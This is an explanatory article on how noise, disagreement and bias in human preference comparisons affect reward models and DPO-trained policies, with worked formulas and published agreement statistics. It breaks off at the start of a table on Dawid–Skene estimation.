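# Noise and uncertainty in human preference data when training reward models and policies

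## How does a model learn from human comparisons, and where does noise enter?

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers they chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to align language models with what users want.

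Human preference judgements are noisy because annotators misread, get tired and disagree with one another, and because the two answers they compare are often about equally good. A training method treats each judgement as evidence of what people prefer, so it relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how annotators make these judgements.

### From a prompt to a recorded label

A comparison starts with a prompt, x. A language model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers, writes two responses. An annotator reads both and reports which is better. The dataset stores the prompt, the response labelled better, y_w (w for "winner"), and the other response, y_l. The simplest format stores nothing else, so it doesn't record how long the annotator hesitated or why they chose as they did.

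Methods for collecting comparisons vary in ways that matter later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, averaging three to five seconds per query. They could also call the clips equally good, which was recorded as half a vote for each, or incomparable, which kept the pair out of the database.

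*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two text datasets that collect preferences differently. In MultiPref, four annotators judge each of about 10,000 pairs and mark the preferred response as significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between the two responses' scores. The standard way to combine several annotators' judgments of a pair is a majority vote, so training treats a 3–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

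### The Bradley–Terry model

The idea that choices between two things are partly random is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone treated a comparison as a contest between two fluctuating impressions, so that a person with settled tastes would still sometimes pick the lesser item. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most preference training now assumes. It gives each response a reward, a single number r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

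P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability.

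A reward model is a neural network trained to supply these numbers, often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one score. Let d, the margin, be the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ(d).

Suppose the network gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. If the annotator chose A, then d = 1, σ(d) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, then d = −1 and the loss is 1.31. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss, σ(−d), which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the current rewards therefore produces a correction 2.7 times as large here as one that agrees with them.

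Suppose 100 annotators judge this same pair, with 73 choosing A and 27 choosing B. The two sets of corrections cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the margin stays at about 1. The 27 votes for B help determine how far apart the rewards should be. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, no finite margin would minimise the loss, because the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. When a dataset has one label per pair, the network can learn the size of the margin only from patterns across similar pairs.

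### From rewards to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers are training to produce preferred responses. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the positive number β sets the price of moving. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate.

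The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The division by β has large effects. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^10, about 22,000. An error of 0.1 in the reward difference, which would shift a 50% choice rate only to 52.5%, multiplies those odds by 2.7.

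Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Any policy thus implies a reward for every response, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison both responses share the prompt, so that term cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts what is left into the reward model's loss:

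loss = −log σ(d), with d = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later, again with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the response labelled better (y_w) has risen by 6 and that of the other (y_l) has fallen by 4. Then d = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the loss is 0.31, as for the reward model above. Each step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with weight βσ(−d). If the label is wrong, the same step makes the worse response more likely, and the annotator's mistake affects the policy directly because there is no separate reward model.

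### Random choices and reversed labels

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that human choices are noisy even when nobody makes a mistake in the ordinary sense. Under the model, if two responses differ in reward by 1, people choose the worse one 27% of the time. The rate falls to under 5% at a difference of 3 and approaches zero as the difference grows.

Christiano and colleagues thought this model underestimated annotators' errors, because people have some constant chance of error even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that the human answered at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers are right, so this amounts to reversing 5% of labels.

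Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, state the general version. An annotator's preference first arises as Bradley–Terry prescribes, with probability p for A. Then, with probability ε, the flip rate, the record shows the reverse. The chance that A appears in the data as the better response is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | A preferred (Bradley–Terry) | A recorded as better (ε = 0.1) |
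|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% |

Bradley–Terry randomness is greatest when two responses are close in reward, and it shrinks as the gap widens. Label flips, which reverse a recorded preference with probability ε, don't change the preference rate for an exact tie. They distort it most when one response is clearly better, because they keep the rate at which that response is recorded as preferred below 1 − ε, however wide the gap. A reward model can learn how close two responses are from the Bradley–Terry randomness, but flips only add error.

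A label favoring the worse response can reflect either the annotator's actual preference or a flipped label. In the row for a difference of 1, B is labeled better 31.5% of the time. About 24 of those percentage points come from annotators who did prefer B, and 7 come from flipped labels. In the row for a difference of 3, flips make up about two thirds of the labels for B. The results for a single pair can't separate the two sources, because a rate of 68.5% for A fits a difference of 1 with 10% flips as well as a difference of 0.78 with no flips. Separating them requires the pattern over many pairs, particularly how often labels favor the worse response when the better one is obvious.

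*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) separates these sources of noise by simulating different annotators for robot-control tasks. One chooses randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, and never reverses its choice by mistake. Another always identifies the better behaviour but reverses 10% of its answers. Others declare ties, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile, or give extra weight to the end of a clip. The two learning algorithms compared coped fairly well with ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly with wrong labels, whether these came from random choice or from reversed answers.

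A single ε for all comparisons is a strong simplification. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the two stages but let the flip probability vary with the prompt and the responses, reasoning that long or hard-to-follow text makes mistakes more likely. This makes the noise content-dependent. Two well-known corrections of DPO, cDPO (label smoothing) and rDPO (an unbiased loss), instead assume random flips, which occur at one fixed rate.

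Some researchers instead place the noise in the reward itself. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, works out the effect of adding bell-curve noise to each response's reward. The noise flattens the S-shaped curve, which approaches 50% everywhere as the noise grows. Unlike flips, this noise puts no fixed ceiling on agreement, because a large enough reward difference still overcomes it.

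### Five sources of noise

The Bradley–Terry model is designed to handle near-ties. When two competent answers to a factual question differ only by a phrase, an annotator who must pick one will choose almost arbitrarily, but the resulting label looks the same as one that records a clear preference.

The flip model best describes slips of attention. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) groups these slips with unclear guidelines and administrative errors as unwanted variation that better procedures can generally remove. Some annotators also give low-quality answers deliberately, to earn more in the same time, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement.

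Systematic bias pushes many annotators in the same direction. Presentation order can cause it, and so can length, since annotators in aggregate tend to favour longer responses. Suppose every annotator values the longer response by an extra 0.5 of reward. The longer of two equally good responses then wins 62% of the time, and hiring more annotators only makes the estimate of that figure more precise. Such labels may fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. The reward model learns the bias as though it were quality, and the error does not show up in the loss.

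Annotators with different values can disagree without any of them making a mistake. For example, one MultiPref prompt is about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods, and annotators could defend preferring either. Xu and Jurgens cite work linking political and racial attitudes to judgements of toxic language, though they add that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less charged tasks. Pooling annotators' choices in a Bradley–Terry model hides this kind of disagreement. If 60% of annotators firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, the best-fitting reward difference is 0.41, the same as if everyone found A very slightly better.

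Annotators interpret unclear prompts differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a HelpSteer2 prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes itself as a server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits. Both are fair readings of the request, so an annotator's label reflects their guess about what the user wanted as much as their view of quality.

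Zhang and colleagues also sorted disagreements in the two datasets by cause. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and differences over length contributed to 38% and 44%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators missed or weighed less heavily, contributed to 14% and 24%. The categories overlap, and the samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset used to develop the scheme and 50 more from each to test it. The researchers agreed only moderately among themselves about the causes (Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance, was just under 0.6). The figures are too rough for a precise breakdown, but they show that much of the disagreement has causes other than inattention.

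### Uncertain judgements and uncertain models

A model may give A a 50% chance of winning a comparison because annotators split evenly on the pair, or because the training data contained nothing like it. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the outcome, as in the first case, and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can resolve the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary, which wouldn't help with the coin.

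Collecting more labels for a pair of responses reduces uncertainty about how often annotators choose each one, but it doesn't reduce the variation in their choices. If the true rate of choosing A over B is 73%, ten independent labels estimate that rate with a standard error of 14 percentage points, and a thousand labels reduce the error to 1.4 points. The next annotator still has a 27% chance of choosing B, however many labels have been collected.

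One way to separate uncertainty in the judgement from uncertainty in the models is to train several reward models and compare their predictions. If all of them give A a 50% chance of being preferred, the uncertainty lies in the judgement. If half say 90% and half say 10%, the average is still 50%, but most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, which accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. Such disagreement occurs in practice. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), reward models with identical configurations gave widely varying scores.

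Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe, and that extra information can turn one kind into the other. For example, if the data records who made each choice, a model can learn to predict at least part of a 60–40 split over values. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) similarly notes that the variation caused by annotation guidelines belongs to the data, but that rewriting the guidelines can reduce it.

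More data may also fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the textbook definition of such uncertainty as reducible, because some gaps in knowledge can be closed only with data from a different source. For example, if all annotators share a bias towards longer answers, another million comparisons from them would not help a reward model separate length from quality, but a modest set of judgements from people who had checked the answers carefully could begin to help.

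## How often do annotators disagree, and is disagreement error?

Two people comparing the same pair of language-model responses usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. They would agree on half the pairs if they chose at random, so some of this agreement is due to chance. Even after correcting for chance, the agreement rate doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because people can make the same mistake or disagree without either being mistaken.

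### Three ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is hard to compare across studies, because the share that luck would produce depends on how many answers are available and how often annotators use each one. Chance-corrected agreement removes that share. The best-known version, Cohen's κ (kappa), is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is raw agreement and c is the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but handed them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure luck gives 0. With two possible answers, each chosen about half the time, c is 0.5 and κ equals 2a − 1, so a raw agreement of 73% becomes 0.46.

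*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends Cohen's κ for two annotators, Fleiss' κ for larger groups who all label every item, and Krippendorff's α when different annotators see different items. α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Weighted versions also reflect how far apart two answers are. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" spans four steps and counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement.

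Test–retest agreement measures how often annotators make the same choice when they judge the same pair again later, without seeing their first answer. A person with settled tastes who reads carefully should repeat their choice even if everyone else would choose differently, so low test–retest agreement suggests unsettled tastes or careless reading rather than a conflict of values between annotators. Few preference datasets contain such repeats.

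### Published rates

Many developers don't report how often their annotators agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most of the major RLHF papers it examined.

In early work on fine-tuning language models from human feedback, people chose the best of four responses. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choices would agree 25% of the time, so the researchers' 60% corresponds to a κ of about 0.47, almost the same as 73% agreement on a two-way choice.

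OpenAI's later summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used two-way choices and supervised its annotators more closely. The annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training pairs. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, so expertise in the task brought no visible gain. The difficulty of the pair made a larger difference. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same policy, and on about 80% of the easiest, which compared a human-written summary with one from a baseline model. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one reader had missed something, although people also tend to conform when they discuss a case.

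For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them for skills such as spotting harmful text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic took a looser approach for its helpful–harmless dataset, letting crowdworkers use their own idea of what was helpful or harmful and checking their writing instead of their labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers on some 320 comparisons, and describes this as poor. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also scored several points lower on it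 than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is possible because training on many people's labels can average out individual mistakes.

Newer datasets keep several judgements per pair, and most also allow ties or degrees of preference, which makes a single agreement percentage less informative. Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). In a version of the data filtered by length, about 26% of the judgements were ties. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, meaning that annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all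 MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides thought their choice was significantly better.

Any measured rate of disagreement depends on which pairs remain in the data. The released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students re-annotate 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair and "no preference" as a third option. The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time, and weighted κ was 0.40. When the researchers removed the most disputed pairs, about 13% of the total, κ rose to 0.64, even though the annotations were no more careful than before.

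### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared answers to queries from their own chat histories, and ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the pairs again. They chose the same response in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first rated one response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated it "slightly better".

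With 75 comparisons, the 68% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences is small enough that it could be due to chance. The scale also offered "about the same", so in some of the 24 mismatches, participants may have moved to a tie instead of changing sides. If that happened in half of them, participants reversed themselves in only 12 of the 63 cases in which they picked a side both times, and agreement in those cases is 81%. The researchers also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which may make them easier to judge than ordinary pairs.

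Dsouza and Kovatchev had students choose between paired responses and also score every response separately from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice in 60% of cases, barely above the 59% agreement between two different students. Many of the mismatches involved a "no preference" answer. A student's scores and direct choice favored opposite responses in 12% of cases, while two different students favored opposite responses in 19%. Pairs that were highly disputed in one format were usually not disputed in the other, so the pairs alone can't explain the disagreement.

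Annotators sometimes give near-identical items very different scores, possibly because they have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for near-identical items that the same annotator had scored more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, 20% of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

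The researchers examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated text was identical. They judged that 25 offered no plausible basis for a preference, and call these non-attitudes, a term from survey research. In 14 others, the annotator could reasonably weigh the response in more than one way. For instance, a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model might look balanced one day and evasive the next. These classifications are the researchers' readings of the content, and the 44 cases include only large inconsistencies, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The cases still bear on the Bradley–Terry assumption, because an annotator who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference that the model can use, while variation in ratings of a routine greeting may not reflect any preference.

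### From agreement to a flip rate

Many corrections for noisy labels need a flip rate, and agreement can supply one under strong assumptions. Suppose that every pair has one better response and that each annotator picks the worse one with probability ε, independently of everyone else. Two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Rearranged, this reads 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², which gives

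ε = [1 − √(2a − 1)] / 2.

If agreement is 68%, 2a − 1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, which makes ε 0.2. On these assumptions, one label in five is wrong. Sampling error alone in the memory study means that this estimate could range from about 12% to 31%.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | κ (chance = 50%) | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Two annotators | 72% | 0.44 | 17% |
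| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 | 16% |
| InstructGPT | Two training annotators | 72.6% | 0.45 | 16% |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% | 0.55 | 13% |
| Anthropic helpful–harmless | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 | 25% |
| Memory use | One person, three days apart | 68% | 0.36 | 20% |

The implied rates rest on the assumption that both parties err equally often. If the researchers in the Anthropic row were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. Models that estimate each annotator's reliability separately do not require equal error rates.

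Near-ties cause a larger problem, because the formula treats the randomness of a close call as if it were a flip. In the two-stage model of Chowdhury and colleagues, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A, agreement follows

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × the average of (2p − 1)² over pairs.

Close calls bring that average below 1, so the simple formula gives only an upper limit on the rate of independent flips. A dataset in which every pair differed in reward by about 1.65 would show 73% agreement with no flips. Agreement of 68% could come from a dataset in which 36% of pairs have an obvious winner and annotators choose at random on the other 64%. The formula would give a 20% flip rate for this second dataset, and correcting for it would be a mistake because no labels were flipped.

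Several votes on the same pair help show whether most annotators share a preference or are choosing at random. On summaries that enough annotators had judged, OpenAI found that replacing one label with the most common of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every label had the same independent chance of error, agreement would rise to 78%. If annotators all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would not rise, because the majority of three random choices is also random. So on many of the disputed pairs, most people leaned the same way. The match with 78% is approximate, since figures of this kind have sampling margins of several points, and it doesn't show whether the minority had misread the summaries or had a less common taste.

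Errors that annotators share don't lower agreement, and can raise it. Suppose that every annotator makes the same error on 30% of pairs, and that on the rest each errs independently 10% of the time. Agreement is then 87% and the formula gives ε = 7%, while 37% of the labels are wrong. In one real case, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained web links, although the links did not work, because they seldom checked facts.

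The same caution applies when language models do the annotating. In a check on 300 pairs, *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed with one another close to 80% of the time and models more than 90% of the time. If disagreements came only from independent errors, 90% agreement would mean that each model flips about 5% of labels. But models may make the same mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found higher agreement among models than among people, and they suggest bias and a lack of diversity as possible reasons.

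Mistakes may also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also studied, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the others. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, adding more of their votes won't cancel the error.

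### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues' classification of disagreements by cause, introduced earlier, also tests whether disagreement is error. Their full taxonomy has ten categories in four classes. The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
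| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, garbled or mistaken content | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. MultiPref includes two responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One lists considerations for 356 words and the other answers in 53, and neither length is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotator error.

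The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred from the responses what could have divided the annotators and didn't ask them. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the split would still count as a difference over length. The table therefore shows how often a reasonable ground for disagreement existed, but carelessness could still have caused any share of the splits. Having annotators judge the same pairs again three days later would separate preferences from slips, because they should repeat a choice based on a taste for short answers but not an accidental one. The retest results above suggest that a sizeable share of choices would change, but they come from other datasets and small samples, so they qualify Zhang and colleagues' claim without overturning it.

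### What a reward model learns from divided votes

If people split evenly on a pair, a reward model that represented their preferences well would score the two responses about equally. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and measured the gap between the higher and lower scores in each pair. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores from aggregated labels, the gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Some gap is bound to appear even for ties, because the lower score is always subtracted from the higher. The gap averaged 1.22 on diverging pairs overall and was larger, at 1.34, on those where both sides felt strongly.

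Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label in MultiPref, instead of the majority vote, made their predictions more cautious on all types of pairs but did not help them identify the divided ones. The average probability given to the favoured response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models identified divided pairs with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438. One likely reason is that a single reward per response cannot represent strong preferences in opposite directions.

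### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what a reward model learns from the pooled judgements of annotators who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or whether they were attending to helpfulness or to safety. They proved that standard preference learning on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equal to a response's average win rate against all the alternatives.

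The result follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the data covers all pairs of responses to a prompt equally often and the model can give each response any reward. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, which requires for every response A that

sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of the share of annotators who prefer A to B.

The right-hand side is A's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

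Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted rewards put B above A by 0.31, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. No annotator has made a mistake, and more labels wouldn't change the result. If the developers had first reduced each pair to its majority label, A would have ranked first. The result also depends on which responses the data includes, since without C the pooled votes would favour A as well.

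Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the ranking is for. B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of annotators put A last, so a developer looking for a broadly acceptable answer might want B. But the developer never made that decision, and the single reward doesn't show that there was one to make. Borda counts also don't account for how much people care, so someone who barely prefers one response has the same weight as someone for whom the other would be harmful.

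Distributional preference learning makes the spread of opinion visible by giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, the model predicts a mean μ and a variance s² for each response, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic. A wide distribution signals that hidden context matters for that response. Bare choices leave the scale undetermined, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no probability.

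Zhang and colleagues also trained their variant on ties and preference strength, which fix the scale, and allowed the two responses' rewards to be correlated. On MultiPref, the variant matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model at predicting choices (66.4% against 66.3% accuracy) and detected divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.615. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.549 and predicted only 53.3% of choices correctly. An AUROC of 0.615 is better than guessing, but a filter built on it would still miss many divided pairs and flag many that weren't divided.

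### When a majority label is defensible

Majority voting can still work where a question has a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* places labelling tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. A dissenting label about an observable fact is probably a mistake, but no single true label exists for judgements at the other end of the scale.

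Forcing agreement on tasks of the second kind can do harm. The paper recounts how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, refined their rules for classifying television violence until annotators agreed closely. The resulting rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would group them together.

The argument for majority votes on factual questions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If annotators are independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But voting lowers accuracy when a shared weakness makes most annotators wrong. If only 40% of annotators notice that a confident answer is false, a majority of five gets it right just 32% of the time.

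Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine labels depends on why the developer is collecting them. When annotators apply a company's policy on the developers' behalf, to cases the developers have no time to judge, disagreement is mostly noise, and it makes sense to test annotators against the developers' own labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a check of this sort, in which the research team sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if agreement was 90% or higher.

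Annotators may instead be providing evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority label. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, the 60–40 split is the finding, and reducing it to one label discards it. In Coyne's remaining case, annotators have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Majority rule is then a natural starting point, but it is justified by fairness, so anyone defending it has to account for minorities who lose on every question.

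A single overall preference often mixes these roles, and Coyne mainly recommends separating them. For example, if a long answer to a physics question contains a wrong formula, annotators who know the physics could decide by majority vote whether the formula is correct. A broader group could say whether the length suits them, and the dataset would preserve their disagreement.

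## How can noise be estimated when the right answer is unknown?

Preference datasets rarely include known correct answers, and many have only one label per comparison, so estimating how many labels are wrong is much easier than identifying which ones are.

### What one label can reveal

Suppose a developer somehow knew the true reward difference d between two responses and had to decide, from a single label, whether that label was a flip. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how often even the best possible method would get this wrong. The method should trust a label that favours the better response and treat a label that favours the worse one as a flip. But under the Bradley–Terry model some genuine labels favour the worse response, and just as large a share of flipped labels favour the better one. If flips and genuine labels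 are equally likely beforehand, the method errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|),

which is 50% for a tie, 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3.

Presumably fewer than half of labels are flipped, which makes flips harder to identify. If the flip rate is 10% and the difference d between two responses is 1, only 23% of labels for the worse response are flips. Treating every label at this difference as genuine is therefore the most accurate guess, but it is right 90% of the time and catches no flips. At this flip rate, a label for the worse response is more likely to be a flip than genuine only when d exceeds about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

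Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. If n comparisons all have the same difference d, the expected number of misjudged labels is about n · e^(−|d|), which drops below 1 only when |d| exceeds log n. For 20,000 comparisons that threshold is 9.9, a difference at which an annotator would prefer the worse response about once in 20,000 tries. Luo and colleagues prove that differences slightly larger than log n on every pair are enough to recover all the flips as the dataset grows. They also prove, for the case of equal odds, that no method can recover them all if a fixed share of the pairs stays below some constant difference. Since real datasets contain many pairs with small differences, nobody can expect an exact list of flipped labels from one label per pair.

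A method can still catch many of the flips on obvious pairs, and it can also estimate the overall flip rate. Among 1,000 pairs with a true difference of 5, about 7 labels would favour the worse response if there were no flips, and about 105 would if the flip rate were 10%. This difference is large enough to estimate the rate to within a couple of percentage points without being sure whether any single label was flipped. However, the developer has to know which pairs are obvious, and in practice that knowledge comes from a model trained on the same noisy labels.

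### Three annotators and no answer key

Repeated labels help because they let us check annotators against one another. The classic method comes from medicine, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answer.

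Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth each judge the same 100 pairs, and every pair has one better response. All three agree on 44 pairs. Ines is outvoted on 12, Omar on 14 and Ruth on 30. The estimation starts from the majority vote, then alternates between two steps.

The method first scores each annotator against the current best guess at the answers, here the majority vote. Ines agrees with the majority vote on 88% of pairs, Omar on 86% and Ruth on 70%.

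Then it uses those scores to reconsider the answers. When Omar and Ruth outvote Ines, the odds in their favour are (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30), about 14.3, and the odds in hers are 0.88/0.12, about 7.3. The majority therefore has only a 66% chance of being right. The next round counts each of these pairs as two thirds of a mistake by Ines and one third of a mistake by each of the others. That lowers Ruth's estimated accuracy to 63%, so her vote carries less weight in the round after that.

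| Outvoted annotator | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
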